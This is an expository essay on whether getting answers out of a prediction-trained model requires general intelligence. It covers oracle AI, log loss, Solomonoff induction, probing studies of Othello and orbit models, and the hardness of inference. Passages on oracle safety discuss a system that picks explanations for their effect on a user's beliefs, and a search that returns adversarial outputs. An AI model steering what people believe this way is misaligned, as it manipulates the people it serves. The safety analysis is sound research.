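# Whether Getting Answers out of a Prediction-Trained Model Requires General Intelligence

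## Predictors, oracles and the argument in three steps

A predictor is a machine-learning system trained only to assign probabilities to hidden or future parts of its data. The large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT start out as predictors, learning to guess how a text continues before they are trained to answer questions. A predictor can come to represent a great deal about the people, places and processes behind its data, but people still need a way to get answers out of it. Since at least 2008, writers on AI safety have disagreed about how much a builder would have to add. Some think an interface made from a modest amount of ordinary software would be enough, while others think the addition would itself have to be a general intelligence, meaning a system competent across most intellectual tasks, including new ones. The disagreement matters for plans to build an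 oracle, an AI system meant to affect the world only by answering questions, because a predictor seems like the natural core of one.

### Training on prediction

The general method is self-supervised learning. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes (2019) quotes the definition given by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook: the system learns to predict one part of its input from the other parts. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden part serves as the right answer. LeCun disliked the older name, "unsupervised learning", because the method provides far more supervision than human labels or rewards do. He thought this was why it could learn more about the structure of the world.

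In a language model the hidden part is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the total penalty is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)].

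The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gives the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. L depends only on these probabilities, not on whether the text is true, useful or an answer to anybody's question.

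Developers who want an assistant still start with a predictor, because predicting text well takes considerable ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with the start of a worked solution. To assign high probability to the right digits, a model needs some equivalent of long multiplication. Their other example is a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a post that he secretly wants for himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and what Linda does not know.

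### Base models and further training

A language model with only this training is called a base model. It treats an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this by comparing a base model's response with that of a model trained to follow instructions. A base model given the question "What is the capital of Peru?" may well continue with "Lima", but it may also continue with more quiz questions, since a page with one such question often has others.

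Further training, which developers call post-training, is meant to change this. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes the purpose of post-training as getting the model to follow users' instructions, which includes answering their questions correctly. In supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage, developers show the model instructions paired with example answers. The model is still predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from answers that somebody picked. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains the next stage in the classic sequence, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and an optimisation algorithm changes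 the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model is now being trained to produce outputs that people prefer, whether or not they are the most likely continuations of a text.

### Oracles

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The name comes from Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate. The entry applies the term only to superintelligent systems, but the difficulty of getting answers out of a predictor also arises with less capable ones.

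The attraction of an oracle is its supposed safety, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) disputed in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued, among other things, that a system needs goals even to pick an answer out of the space of possible responses. A commenter on the essay, posting as Shane, sketched what may be the purest version of a predictor-based oracle. The machine combines all incoming information into one enormous probability distribution and then halts. People query it by examining the distribution, for instance to find the probability of one future event given another. Shane likened it to a very fancy file compressor. Another commenter expected forecasting machines to arrive before question-answering ones, and warned that asking a forecasting machine an ordinary question would take some work.

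The problem of reporting results came up again in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that people build AI as a tool. *Tools versus agents* (2012) quotes the proposal's two steps: the system calculates which action would maximise some chosen quantity, then summarises the calculation in a user-friendly manner. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky identified four components of this design that nobody had explained: a grasp of what the user wants, a world model, a planner, and a function that explains the result to the user. The last is harder than it looks. For the chess computer Deep Blue, the full explanation of why a pawn has to move is a tree of billions of move sequences. One participant in the surrounding debate suspected that any process able to turn raw calculations into descriptions people can follow would itself need a great deal of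 intelligence. The argument below grew out of that suspicion.

In the same year Luke Muehlhauser, working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey, published a taxonomy of oracle AIs on LessWrong. It first separates oracles that pursue goals from systems that are only very capable calculators, and then divides the calculators into advisors, question-answerers and predictors. An advisor works out what people ought to do. A question-answerer takes a body of data and a question and "somehow" computes the answer. A predictor takes a body of data, but no question, and returns a probability distribution over future data. Muehlhauser noted in passing that to use a predictor well, people must therefore specify which strings of future data interest them and then interpret the output. He treated this mainly as a reason to doubt that people could keep a predictor from influencing them. But these two steps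 are also most of the difference between a predictor and a question-answerer, and his definition of a question-answerer includes both under the word "somehow".

Byrnes came to nearly the opposite view in 2019, writing that once a predictive world model exists, using it mainly requires building an interface, not an intelligence. The reason, given in Byrnes's earlier post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), was that a model fitted to everything on the internet already has an excellent command of natural language, so the code around it can be unintelligent. Byrnes did not think building the interface would be easy. Designs of this kind are still under development. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for "Scientist AI", a predictor trained to model what is true instead of what a human would say.

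### The argument

Some vocabulary makes the dispute easier to state. A world model is whatever inside a system represents how the things behind its data are arranged and change. Extraction is the whole process of getting an answer out of a predictor, and it has two parts. Locating means finding, or computing, the part of the world model that settles the question. Translating means turning what was located into a form that a person understands, and the translator is whatever does this: a prompt, a small program that reads the model's internal states, a second model, or a person. Modelling, locating and translating are the three steps. The argument that they lead to general intelligence goes like this:

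1. A system that predicts rich data accurately must contain a world model.
2. Any one question concerns only a small part of that model.
3. To answer the question, something must locate that part.
4. The located part is in the system's own internal form, so something must translate it for the person who asked.
5. Translating the answers to arbitrary questions requires general intelligence.
6. Therefore an oracle built on a predictor contains a general intelligence.

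Suppose a predictor has been fitted to decades of radar images and weather-station readings. If someone asks whether a village fair will need its tents on Saturday, a short program with no general intelligence can look up the chance of rain in one valley on one afternoon and print "probably, after four o'clock". If someone asks why last summer was so dry, the answer involves thousands of interacting quantities. To reply usefully, an oracle has to pick the few that matter to this person and explain them in terms the person already understands. The word "arbitrary" in premise 5 covers this second sort of question, along with every sort that nobody anticipated when writing the program. The argument doesn't apply to an oracle that answers only a fixed list of questions.

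Some of the premises are more secure than others. Premise 1 is widely accepted in some form, but the argument requires the predictor's world model to include the things people will ask about. A predictor could do well on most of its data by learning shallow regularities, without modeling all of those things. The next section examines how much of the world a predictor has to model.

Premises 2 and 3 obscure how difficult it can be to locate an answer. A world model can contain enough information to determine an answer without storing the answer itself. The rules of chess determine the result of a perfectly played game, but nobody can tell the result just by reading them. In such cases, locating the answer requires inference or a long search, which might demand more intelligence than translating it does. If so, the argument would be right that an oracle has general intelligence but wrong about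 where in the oracle it lies. The section on lookup, inference and search discusses this possibility.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, which several sections address. One section breaks translation into parts and covers how to measure the capability each part needs. The sections after it discuss possible translators. The predictor can do its own translating if a prompt leads it to produce the answer as predicted text, or a second model can learn to read the predictor's internal states. The hardest test is a predictor whose data contain no language, where Byrnes's reason for optimism does not apply.

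The step from premise 5 to the conclusion also has a gap, because it assumes that the translating happens inside the oracle. A person could do it instead, as when a meteorologist reads pressure charts and explains them to a farmer. Premises 1 to 5 could then all be true and the conclusion false, because the general intelligence would come from outside the machine. The argument also leaves open whether a translated answer reports what the model represents or only sounds as if it does, a question covered in a later section.

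### Three claims in one conclusion

"Contains a general intelligence" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The whole-system claim is that the predictor and everything added to it are together competent across most intellectual tasks. The translator claim is stronger, because the translator would have to be that competent without the predictor. The agency claim is a separate claim that the system, or its translator, must have agency, meaning that it must choose outputs for the sake of their effects on the world.

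Suppose that a predictor fitted to most of human writing is already a general intelligence, and that a ten-word prompt is enough to make it answer questions. The whole-system claim is then true, but the translator claim is false, because the translator is only the prompt. The example also would not establish premise 5, which says that translation *requires* generality. The predictor may be general because prediction needed it, and translation may use only a small part of that generality. To test the premise, we would need to study predictors that are not general, or translators small enough to assess separately.

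If the translator claim holds, a team that wants to build an oracle and has an excellent predictor must still build a general intelligence before it can ask the predictor an open-ended question, so starting from prediction saves little work. If only the whole-system claim holds, the predictor already provides the generality and the remaining work may be small, which is roughly Byrnes's position.

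Agency does not follow from either. A system could translate anything while choosing every word by a fixed rule, such as taking the most likely continuation, without considering what the reader will do next. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. Finding the string of bits most likely to follow another string on a web page is a sort of optimisation, but the dangerous sort is writing a bit because one anticipates that a human will read it and act on it.

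Translation, however, makes that line harder to draw, because explaining something well means choosing words for their effect on what another person believes. When Yudkowsky tried to restate "describe the consequences to the user" more formally, he got a system that models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. By the definition above, that system is an agent, though only over a very small part of the world. How much competence good translation needs is a separate question from whether it has to work this way or could rely equally well on a rule learned from examples of good explanations.

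### The pure case and the systems in use

The argument is about a pure predictor with a translator attached, which hardly anyone uses. The assistants people talk to are predictors that have been trained further, and this affects what we can conclude from them about the argument.

Further training is a form of extraction work. It uses human judgement, data and computation to get answers out, and stores the result in the same weights that hold the world model, so nobody can isolate the translator and measure its size. An assistant's good answers are therefore weak evidence of how small a translator would be enough for a pure predictor. Base models are better evidence. Marks and colleagues point out that one can already use them as rudimentary assistants by formatting the input as a dialogue. In 2021 researchers did this with a prompt of fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant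 behaved helpfully. The model was still only predicting, but after those examples a helpful reply was the most likely continuation.

Base models are not quite pure either. Developers of coding models now add a "midtraining" stage between training on the general corpus and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which publishes a recipe for this stage, reports that leading systems use hundreds of billions of tokens in it, from long documents and data suited to software agents. The task may still be prediction, but developers choose the data with the later use in mind. *Position* counts midtraining as part of pre-training, so a model that has been through it can still be called a base model. Whether a recent base model can stand in for the pure case therefore depends on the data used late in its training.

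The two cases also differ in agency. The penalty L scores each guess against existing text. Reinforcement learning favours outputs for their effects, even if the only effect is a high score from a reward model. Signs of agency in an assistant are therefore not necessarily evidence about the predictor it was trained from. Marks and colleagues think that further training mostly refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, which they call the Assistant, and that most of an assistant's behaviour comes from that character's traits. They leave open whether there is any source of agency outside that character.

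*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some direct evidence on which of the three steps further training alters. It compares six base models with their further-trained versions, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to test what the models represented. It then compares the probes' results with the models' own answers. One task was to tell German texts by human writers from texts by AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not and often reversed them. Further training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34 on average, on a measure where zero is chance and negative values mean a reversed ordering. A second task was to judge whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that made no use of it,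 and further training corrected this. In both tasks the larger change was in how the models turned representations into answers, although the representations also shifted in some models. A base model's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, and an assistant's right answer may depend a good deal on its further training.

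## How much of the world a predictor has to model

Premise 1 of the argument is that a system cannot predict rich data accurately without a world model. Training changes a predictor only through its penalty for prediction errors, so whether the premise holds depends on how much that penalty falls when the predictor models some part of the world accurately.

### What log loss measures

The usual name for the penalty L is log loss. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability given to the true word costs one more bit. Suppose the data come from a source with true probabilities μ(x), and a predictor assigns probabilities q(x). Its average loss splits into two parts:

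Σ μ(x) log₂ [1/q(x)] = Σ μ(x) log₂ [1/μ(x)] + Σ μ(x) log₂ [μ(x)/q(x)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source, the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. No predictor can do better than that on average. The last sum is the excess loss, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from μ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and μ are the same. If rain falls on three days in four, a predictor that always gives even odds loses 1 bit a day. The entropy is 0.81 bits, so the excess is 0.19 bits. For a text, where each word depends on the words before it, the total excess is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the contexts the source produces.

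Lowering log loss therefore means bringing the predictor's probabilities, q, closer to the true ones. The loss depends on q but not on how the predictor produces it, so an enormous lookup table and a faithful simulation would have the same loss if their probabilities agreed. The pressure towards a world model is indirect and arises because, for rich data, the table would be impossibly large, and some model of the source is usually the most compact way to get the probabilities right.

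### The ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what a predictor could achieve with unlimited computation. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and favours short ones. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), which treats today's models as rough versions of this ideal, gives the definition. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and assign to each string of bits x the weight

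M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). As data arrive, programs that print something else drop out of the sum, and the remaining ones determine the prediction.

Let K be the length of the shortest program for the true source. If the source is deterministic, that program always matches the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−K), and the total loss, −log₂ M(x), never exceeds K bits, however long the sequence. For a random source, M is, up to a constant factor, a weighted mixture of all computable sources, in which the true source μ has weight 2^(−K). The mixture therefore gives every string at least 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives it, so its log loss exceeds μ's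 by at most K bits. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that the total expected excess log loss of such a mixture over an infinite sequence is at most K bits. If the shortest program for a source takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code, the expected excess over the first million predictions averages at most 0.01 bits per prediction, and the average keeps shrinking after that. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, even for events arbitrarily far ahead.

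So a learner that starts with no knowledge of a subject can learn to predict any computable source about as well as someone who knew the source from the start, and the complexity of the source limits how much extra error the learner makes along the way. But nobody can run this learner, because M is uncomputable, although computable functions can approximate it ever more closely. The bound also covers only predictions. Even if one program ends up with nearly all the weight, it is a string of bits with no labels to show which variable is temperature or which subroutine models rivers. Solomonoff induction would complete the modelling step, but all of the locating and translating would remain.

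A predictor that comes close to the ideal can still lack the ideal's guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that even if a predictor's divergence from the ideal mixture is at most some small number η, its total error on a source of complexity K can grow like K + η × 2^K. If η is one millionth and K is only 40, the second term is over a million. The error can grow this large because the source contributes only about 2^(−K) of the average, so a predictor can do terribly on it and hardly raise its average loss. This is a worst case, and trained networks may do much better, but ordinary training has a milder form of the same weakness.

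### Rare facts and undetermined ones

Suppose a fact helps predict one word in ten million. At that word, a model that has learned the fact gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, and a model that hasn't gives it 1/64, a difference of 5 bits. Learning the fact therefore lowers the average loss by 5 × 10⁻⁷ bits per word. A slight improvement in placing commas, which lowers the loss by a hundredth of a bit on one word in twenty, would reduce the average a thousand times as much. In a corpus of ten trillion words, the fact would still help a million times and lower the total loss by five million bits, so an ideal learner would certainly learn it. A network with limited room in its weights, trained by noisy updates, might not. People also don't ask questions in proportion to how often the answers help predict the next word. For example, a doctor may need to know about a drug interaction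 that only three papers mention.

Training pushes a predictor to model rare cases much more strongly when many of them share a mechanism. Hardly any text contains 347 × 28, but a procedure for long multiplication improves the prediction of every worked product in the corpus. This is the main reason to expect predictors to learn general mechanisms as well as isolated facts. It applies only where the mechanism reduces prediction error more than shortcuts that would use the same capacity.

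More training is no help at all when two different worlds would produce the same data. Let z₁ and z₂ be two possible values of a latent variable, a quantity that influences the data but that nobody observes. If the data x are equally probable under both, Bayes' rule gives

P(z₁ | x) / P(z₂ | x) = P(z₁) / P(z₂).

When two hypotheses assign the same probability to the data, the data can't change their relative odds. A gauge on a reservoir, for example, registers the total inflow but not how much of it was rain and how much was melted snow. If future levels depend only on the total, a predictor can forecast them perfectly without representing the split. Solomonoff induction has the same limit, since two programs that print the same data keep the same relative weights forever. Such a predictor's answer to a question about the snow would reflect only its prior assumptions. Learning the split requires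 different data, such as temperature readings from the mountains.

### Board games and hidden states

Researchers have found both genuine world models and surprising gaps in prediction-trained networks. The best-known positive result comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs that they enclose. The paper trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game with one of the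 four possible opening moves, a quarter of the whole game tree.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, the team altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

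Simpler linear probes had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got them to work by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Accuracy rose to 99.6%. The network had a good model of the board, organised by a distinction the first researchers hadn't thought to look for. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suspect that it uses shortcuts, because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99%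 accuracy.

Othello is a favourable case for premise 1. The legal moves depend on discs all over the board, so tracking the board better improves nearly every prediction. The moves so far also fully determine the board. In most data, a predictor has to infer the state of the source and can't be certain of it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studпied what a transformer represents under that uncertainty, using data from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move.

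One simple process of this kind repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "0 1" can tell that the random bit is next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees "1 0" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But the predictions for the symbol after that differ, because it is certain to be a 0 in the first case and is a 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. An ideal observer must therefore track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which can contain more information than the prediction for the next symbol.

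The transformer is trained to predict one symbol at a time, but it also kept distinctions that matter for later predictions. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and a linear map from the network's activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre. Another process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, so it isn't peculiar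 to transformers. However, all of these processes have only a handful of hidden states, and a small network can learn them nearly perfectly.

### Orbits without Newton

Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system, and rounded the coordinates to 7,000 bins per axis. After training on these 20 billion tokens, a 109-million-parameter model predicted positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999.

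Vafa and colleagues tested the model by training it further on small new datasets and watching how it generalised, rather than by looking inside it. They reasoned that a model with Newtonian mechanics should extend a few examples of forces in a Newtonian way. But when given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The team then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find the law its outputs followed. The correct law makes force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different nonsensical formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A reference model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

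The training objective helps to explain how the team's Othello models failed. When the researchers trained one to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the models also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Pretraining didn't make the transformer more consistent when different sequences of moves led to the same board. The pretrained model scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained copy scored 0.71. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes what such models learn as "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. The article's example is a language model that gave almost perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

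Two replies in 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment showed about the original predictor. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment with the model frozen, training only a linear probe to read off the force. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full retraining and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, and retraining on such narrow data weakened the model's representations of speed and radius. The team also found that full retraining can overstate what a predictor knew. In a supernova simulation that the predictors had learned badly, frozen probes recovered almost nothing, but full retraining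 reached a correlation of 0.71 because the model learned the task afresh.

This is good evidence that the orbit model represented something close to the force, but weaker evidence that it had Newton's law. The frozen readings were off by 24.5% on average, and the formula recovered from them combined an inverse-square term with a residual that isn't part of the law. The data may partly explain these errors. A light planet's acceleration hardly depends on its own mass, so its orbit leaves that mass, and therefore the force on it, largely undetermined. Vafa and colleagues' reference model received the masses directly, while the transformer had only positions. However, the lack of mass data can't explain formulas that omit distance altogether.

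Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the original model. It rounded positions to bins, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the model could use. When it could use two, its activations encoded the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The model with 100 positions also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

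The same orbits supported two internal models, and the one that resembled Kepler's predicted more accurately, so better prediction did not lead to the deeper theory. Someone who wanted to know a force might still be able to calculate it from the ellipse, but that calculation would be part of the work of finding the answer.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to supply the missing physics during training. Transformers that also had to estimate angular momentum forecast orbits better, even though they didn't use the estimate to make the forecasts. But a more accurate reading of a physical quantity didn't reliably lead to better long-range predictions. The team's experiments with images of pendulums show that accurate one-step predictions may not guarantee accurate long-range ones. A model trained to predict one step ahead had a typical error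 of 0.88 radians in the pendulum's angle when it ran for 400 steps on its own predictions. A version that used learned equations of mechanics to advance the pendulum had an error of 0.22 radians.

These experiments are compatible with only a modest version of Premise 1. An accurate predictor has to represent the distinctions that affect its data often enough to matter, in some form that gives the right probabilities. It need not use the variables a physicist would choose, and it may leave out anything its data rarely or never depend on.

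### Prediction in the limit

Othello and orbits are narrow subjects, but some writers on AI safety make a much broader claim about text. They argue that as log loss on the whole of human writing approaches its floor, the predictor must converge on general intelligence. Human writing includes proofs, plans, arguments, laboratory reports and computer logs, and a predictor with no excess loss would have to continue each of them as well as anything could from the same context. It would also have to exceed human ability at some tasks. For example, a person can fill a web page with products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, just by multiplying. To predict the factors from the product, a model has to factorise, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist learns a result by doing the experiment, while a predictor has to work it out from the description of the method.

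For an ideal predictor, the claim is nearly a theorem. Zero excess loss means that the predictor's distribution q equals the source's distribution μ, so its continuations show whatever competence the source shows in the same contexts. If the source is computable, Solomonoff's bound shows that an ideal learner's total excess loss is finite, so its predictions get arbitrarily close to μ. Human writing probably covers most intellectual tasks, though the mathematics cannot settle this, and skills that people pass on by demonstration are less well covered.

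Real predictors do not reach the limit, and a model with a small excess loss can still lack many facts and abilities. An excess of 0.01 bits per word is enough to account for 20,000 missing facts or abilities of the size in the earlier example. These are likely to include difficult abilities, because they take a lot of training to learn and text that requires them, such as pages of factorised numbers, is rare. The loss is also an average over only those contexts that occur in the data. General intelligence includes competence at new tasks, but a prompt that sets a really new task has almost no weight in that average. For example, the Manhattan model's very low loss on ordinary routes did not show how well it would navigate when streets were closed.

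The claim also depends on the data being text or something equally varied. A perfect predictor of simulated orbits would only be able to calculate orbits. Prediction leads to general intelligence only if the data contain the products of general intelligence, or of processes that take general intelligence to predict.

These objections concern how soon a given ability appears and which gaps remain, and they don't show a limit on what text prediction can achieve. A system can be competent at most intellectual tasks long before its excess loss reaches zero. The claim is convincing as an account of where better text prediction leads, but much less convincing as a guarantee about any particular model.

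If it is right, a sufficiently good text predictor is already general before anyone tries to extract answers from it. That would make the whole-system claim true but wouldn't support the translator claim.

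## Finding the relevant information: lookup, inference and search

Even if a predictor's world model determines the answer to a question, something still has to extract that answer, and the difficulty of doing so varies enormously. A railway timetable, treated as a very simple world model, shows the range. Finding out when the 9.15 reaches the coast takes only lookup, because the traveller just has to find the right row and column. Working out when they will get home after missing a connection takes inference, because no entry contains the answer but a few steps of arithmetic produce it. Finding the quickest trip that visits all forty stations takes search. The timetable determines this answer too, but no simple calculation leads straight to it, so someone has to generate and compare candidates from about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders.

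Work that people or machines do in advance can turn search or inference into lookup. Programmers have computed the outcome of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results, so a question that once took a long search now takes a lookup. Similarly, if a type of inference comes up often enough in a predictor's training data, the network may learn to produce the result directly.

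Lookup can also be difficult the first time. The colours of the Othello discs were present in the network's activations, but simple probes found them only after Nanda and colleagues trained the probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white. Each reading after that took little work, whereas inference and search can take a great deal of work for every new question.

### Why a complete model can be expensive to question

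A Bayesian network is a world model with everything labelled. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the right table entries gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_n | parents of x_n).

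Such a model needs no deciphering, but computing an answer from it can still be hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe, no algorithm can perform exact inference on every network in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

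The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether any assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies them all. Give each of the n letters a variable that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin. Give each condition a variable that is true exactly when the condition holds. Then combine the conditions, two at a time, into a final variable Y that is true only if all of them hold. No table has more than eight rows, and

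P(Y is true) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ⁿ.

Anyone who can compute this probability can tell whether the puzzle has a solution, because the probability is above zero only if a solution exists. With 100 letters, the network may need fewer than a thousand small tables, but there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

Accepting approximate answers only partly avoids the difficulty. Simulating the network a few thousand times gives P(Y is true) to within a few percentage points, but it can't distinguish zero from one in 10³⁰. Estimating the probability of A given that Y is true this way requires simulations in which Y is true, and these may never occur. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating such conditional probabilities is NP-hard too.

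These results concern the worst case. If the arrows form a tree, exact inference is fast, and many practical networks are close enough to trees for this to hold. The theorem rules out a general interface that can efficiently answer every question whose answer a world model determines. Training makes a predictor quick at one family of queries, predicting the next piece of data from the earlier ones. People often want to reason in the other direction, from an effect to its cause or from a goal to the means.

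### Multiplying and factoring

Suppose a predictor's training data consist of lines such as "61 × 53 = 3233", each with two randomly chosen primes and their product. Nobody can predict the primes, so the loss on them never falls below their entropy. Once both primes have appeared, the product is certain, so a predictor that can multiply has no excess loss and is a perfect model of its data.

Now suppose someone asks which two primes multiply to 3233. The model determines the answer, because by Bayes' rule the probability of primes p and q given their product N is proportional to P(p, q) if p × q = N, and is zero otherwise. The formula leaves only 61 and 53, in either order, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. The simplest method is to divide 3233 by each prime in turn, which succeeds on the sixteenth attempt, with 53.

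Multiplying and factoring take similar effort for small numbers, but the gap widens quickly. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 one-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a second. Factoring the product by trial division could require more than 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but even the best known for ordinary computers have running times that grow faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. Training a model on reversed lines, such as "3233 = 61 × 53", would not make a fast method easier to find.

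In this example the modelling is perfect and there is almost nothing to translate, since the answer is two numbers in ordinary digits. All the difficulty is in finding them, though the program that does this can be a few lines long. It generates pairs of primes, has the predictor multiply each pair, and stops when the product matches. Program length and computation are separate components of the difficulty of extraction, and this short program needs an astronomical amount of computation.

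Finding a checkable answer never strictly requires intelligence, but without intelligence the search would usually take longer than the age of the universe. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single short program that can solve any problem whose solutions can be checked. It runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some program of ℓ bits finds the solution in time t, Levin's method takes roughly 2^ℓ × t. For a program of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the method is about 10³⁰¹ times slower than running that program directly.

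Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to make a related point in the 2012 reply to Karnofsky. The rules of the cube fit on a page and a solution is a list of moves, yet it took decades of mathematics and programming before people could solve any position in 20 moves. Yudkowsky argued that an oracle would have to be capable of original computer science to beat human solutions to such problems. It would need that ability to find the moves, since listing them is easy.

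### The exchange about Alzheimer's disease

The same issue came up in the 2019 discussion under Byrnes's post *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. Byrnes had suggested asking an oracle how a human would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without general AI. A predictor of human writing would tend to describe the sort of cure that people want and would plausibly look for, so the answer should be effective and acceptable.

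A commenter agreed that such a predictor would take common sense for granted, but objected that a cure for Alzheimer's is hard to find. A language model trained on medical textbooks would report what people had said about curing the disease. It could output a cure directly only if its world model already had something like a "cure for Alzheimer's" dimension. Otherwise the system would have to take many logical steps to narrow down the possibilities until something fitted. The commenter concluded that the design lacked search, and that adding it would weaken the protection that came from imitating human writing. A deep search might return the equivalent of an adversarial example, an input optimised to fool a classifier.

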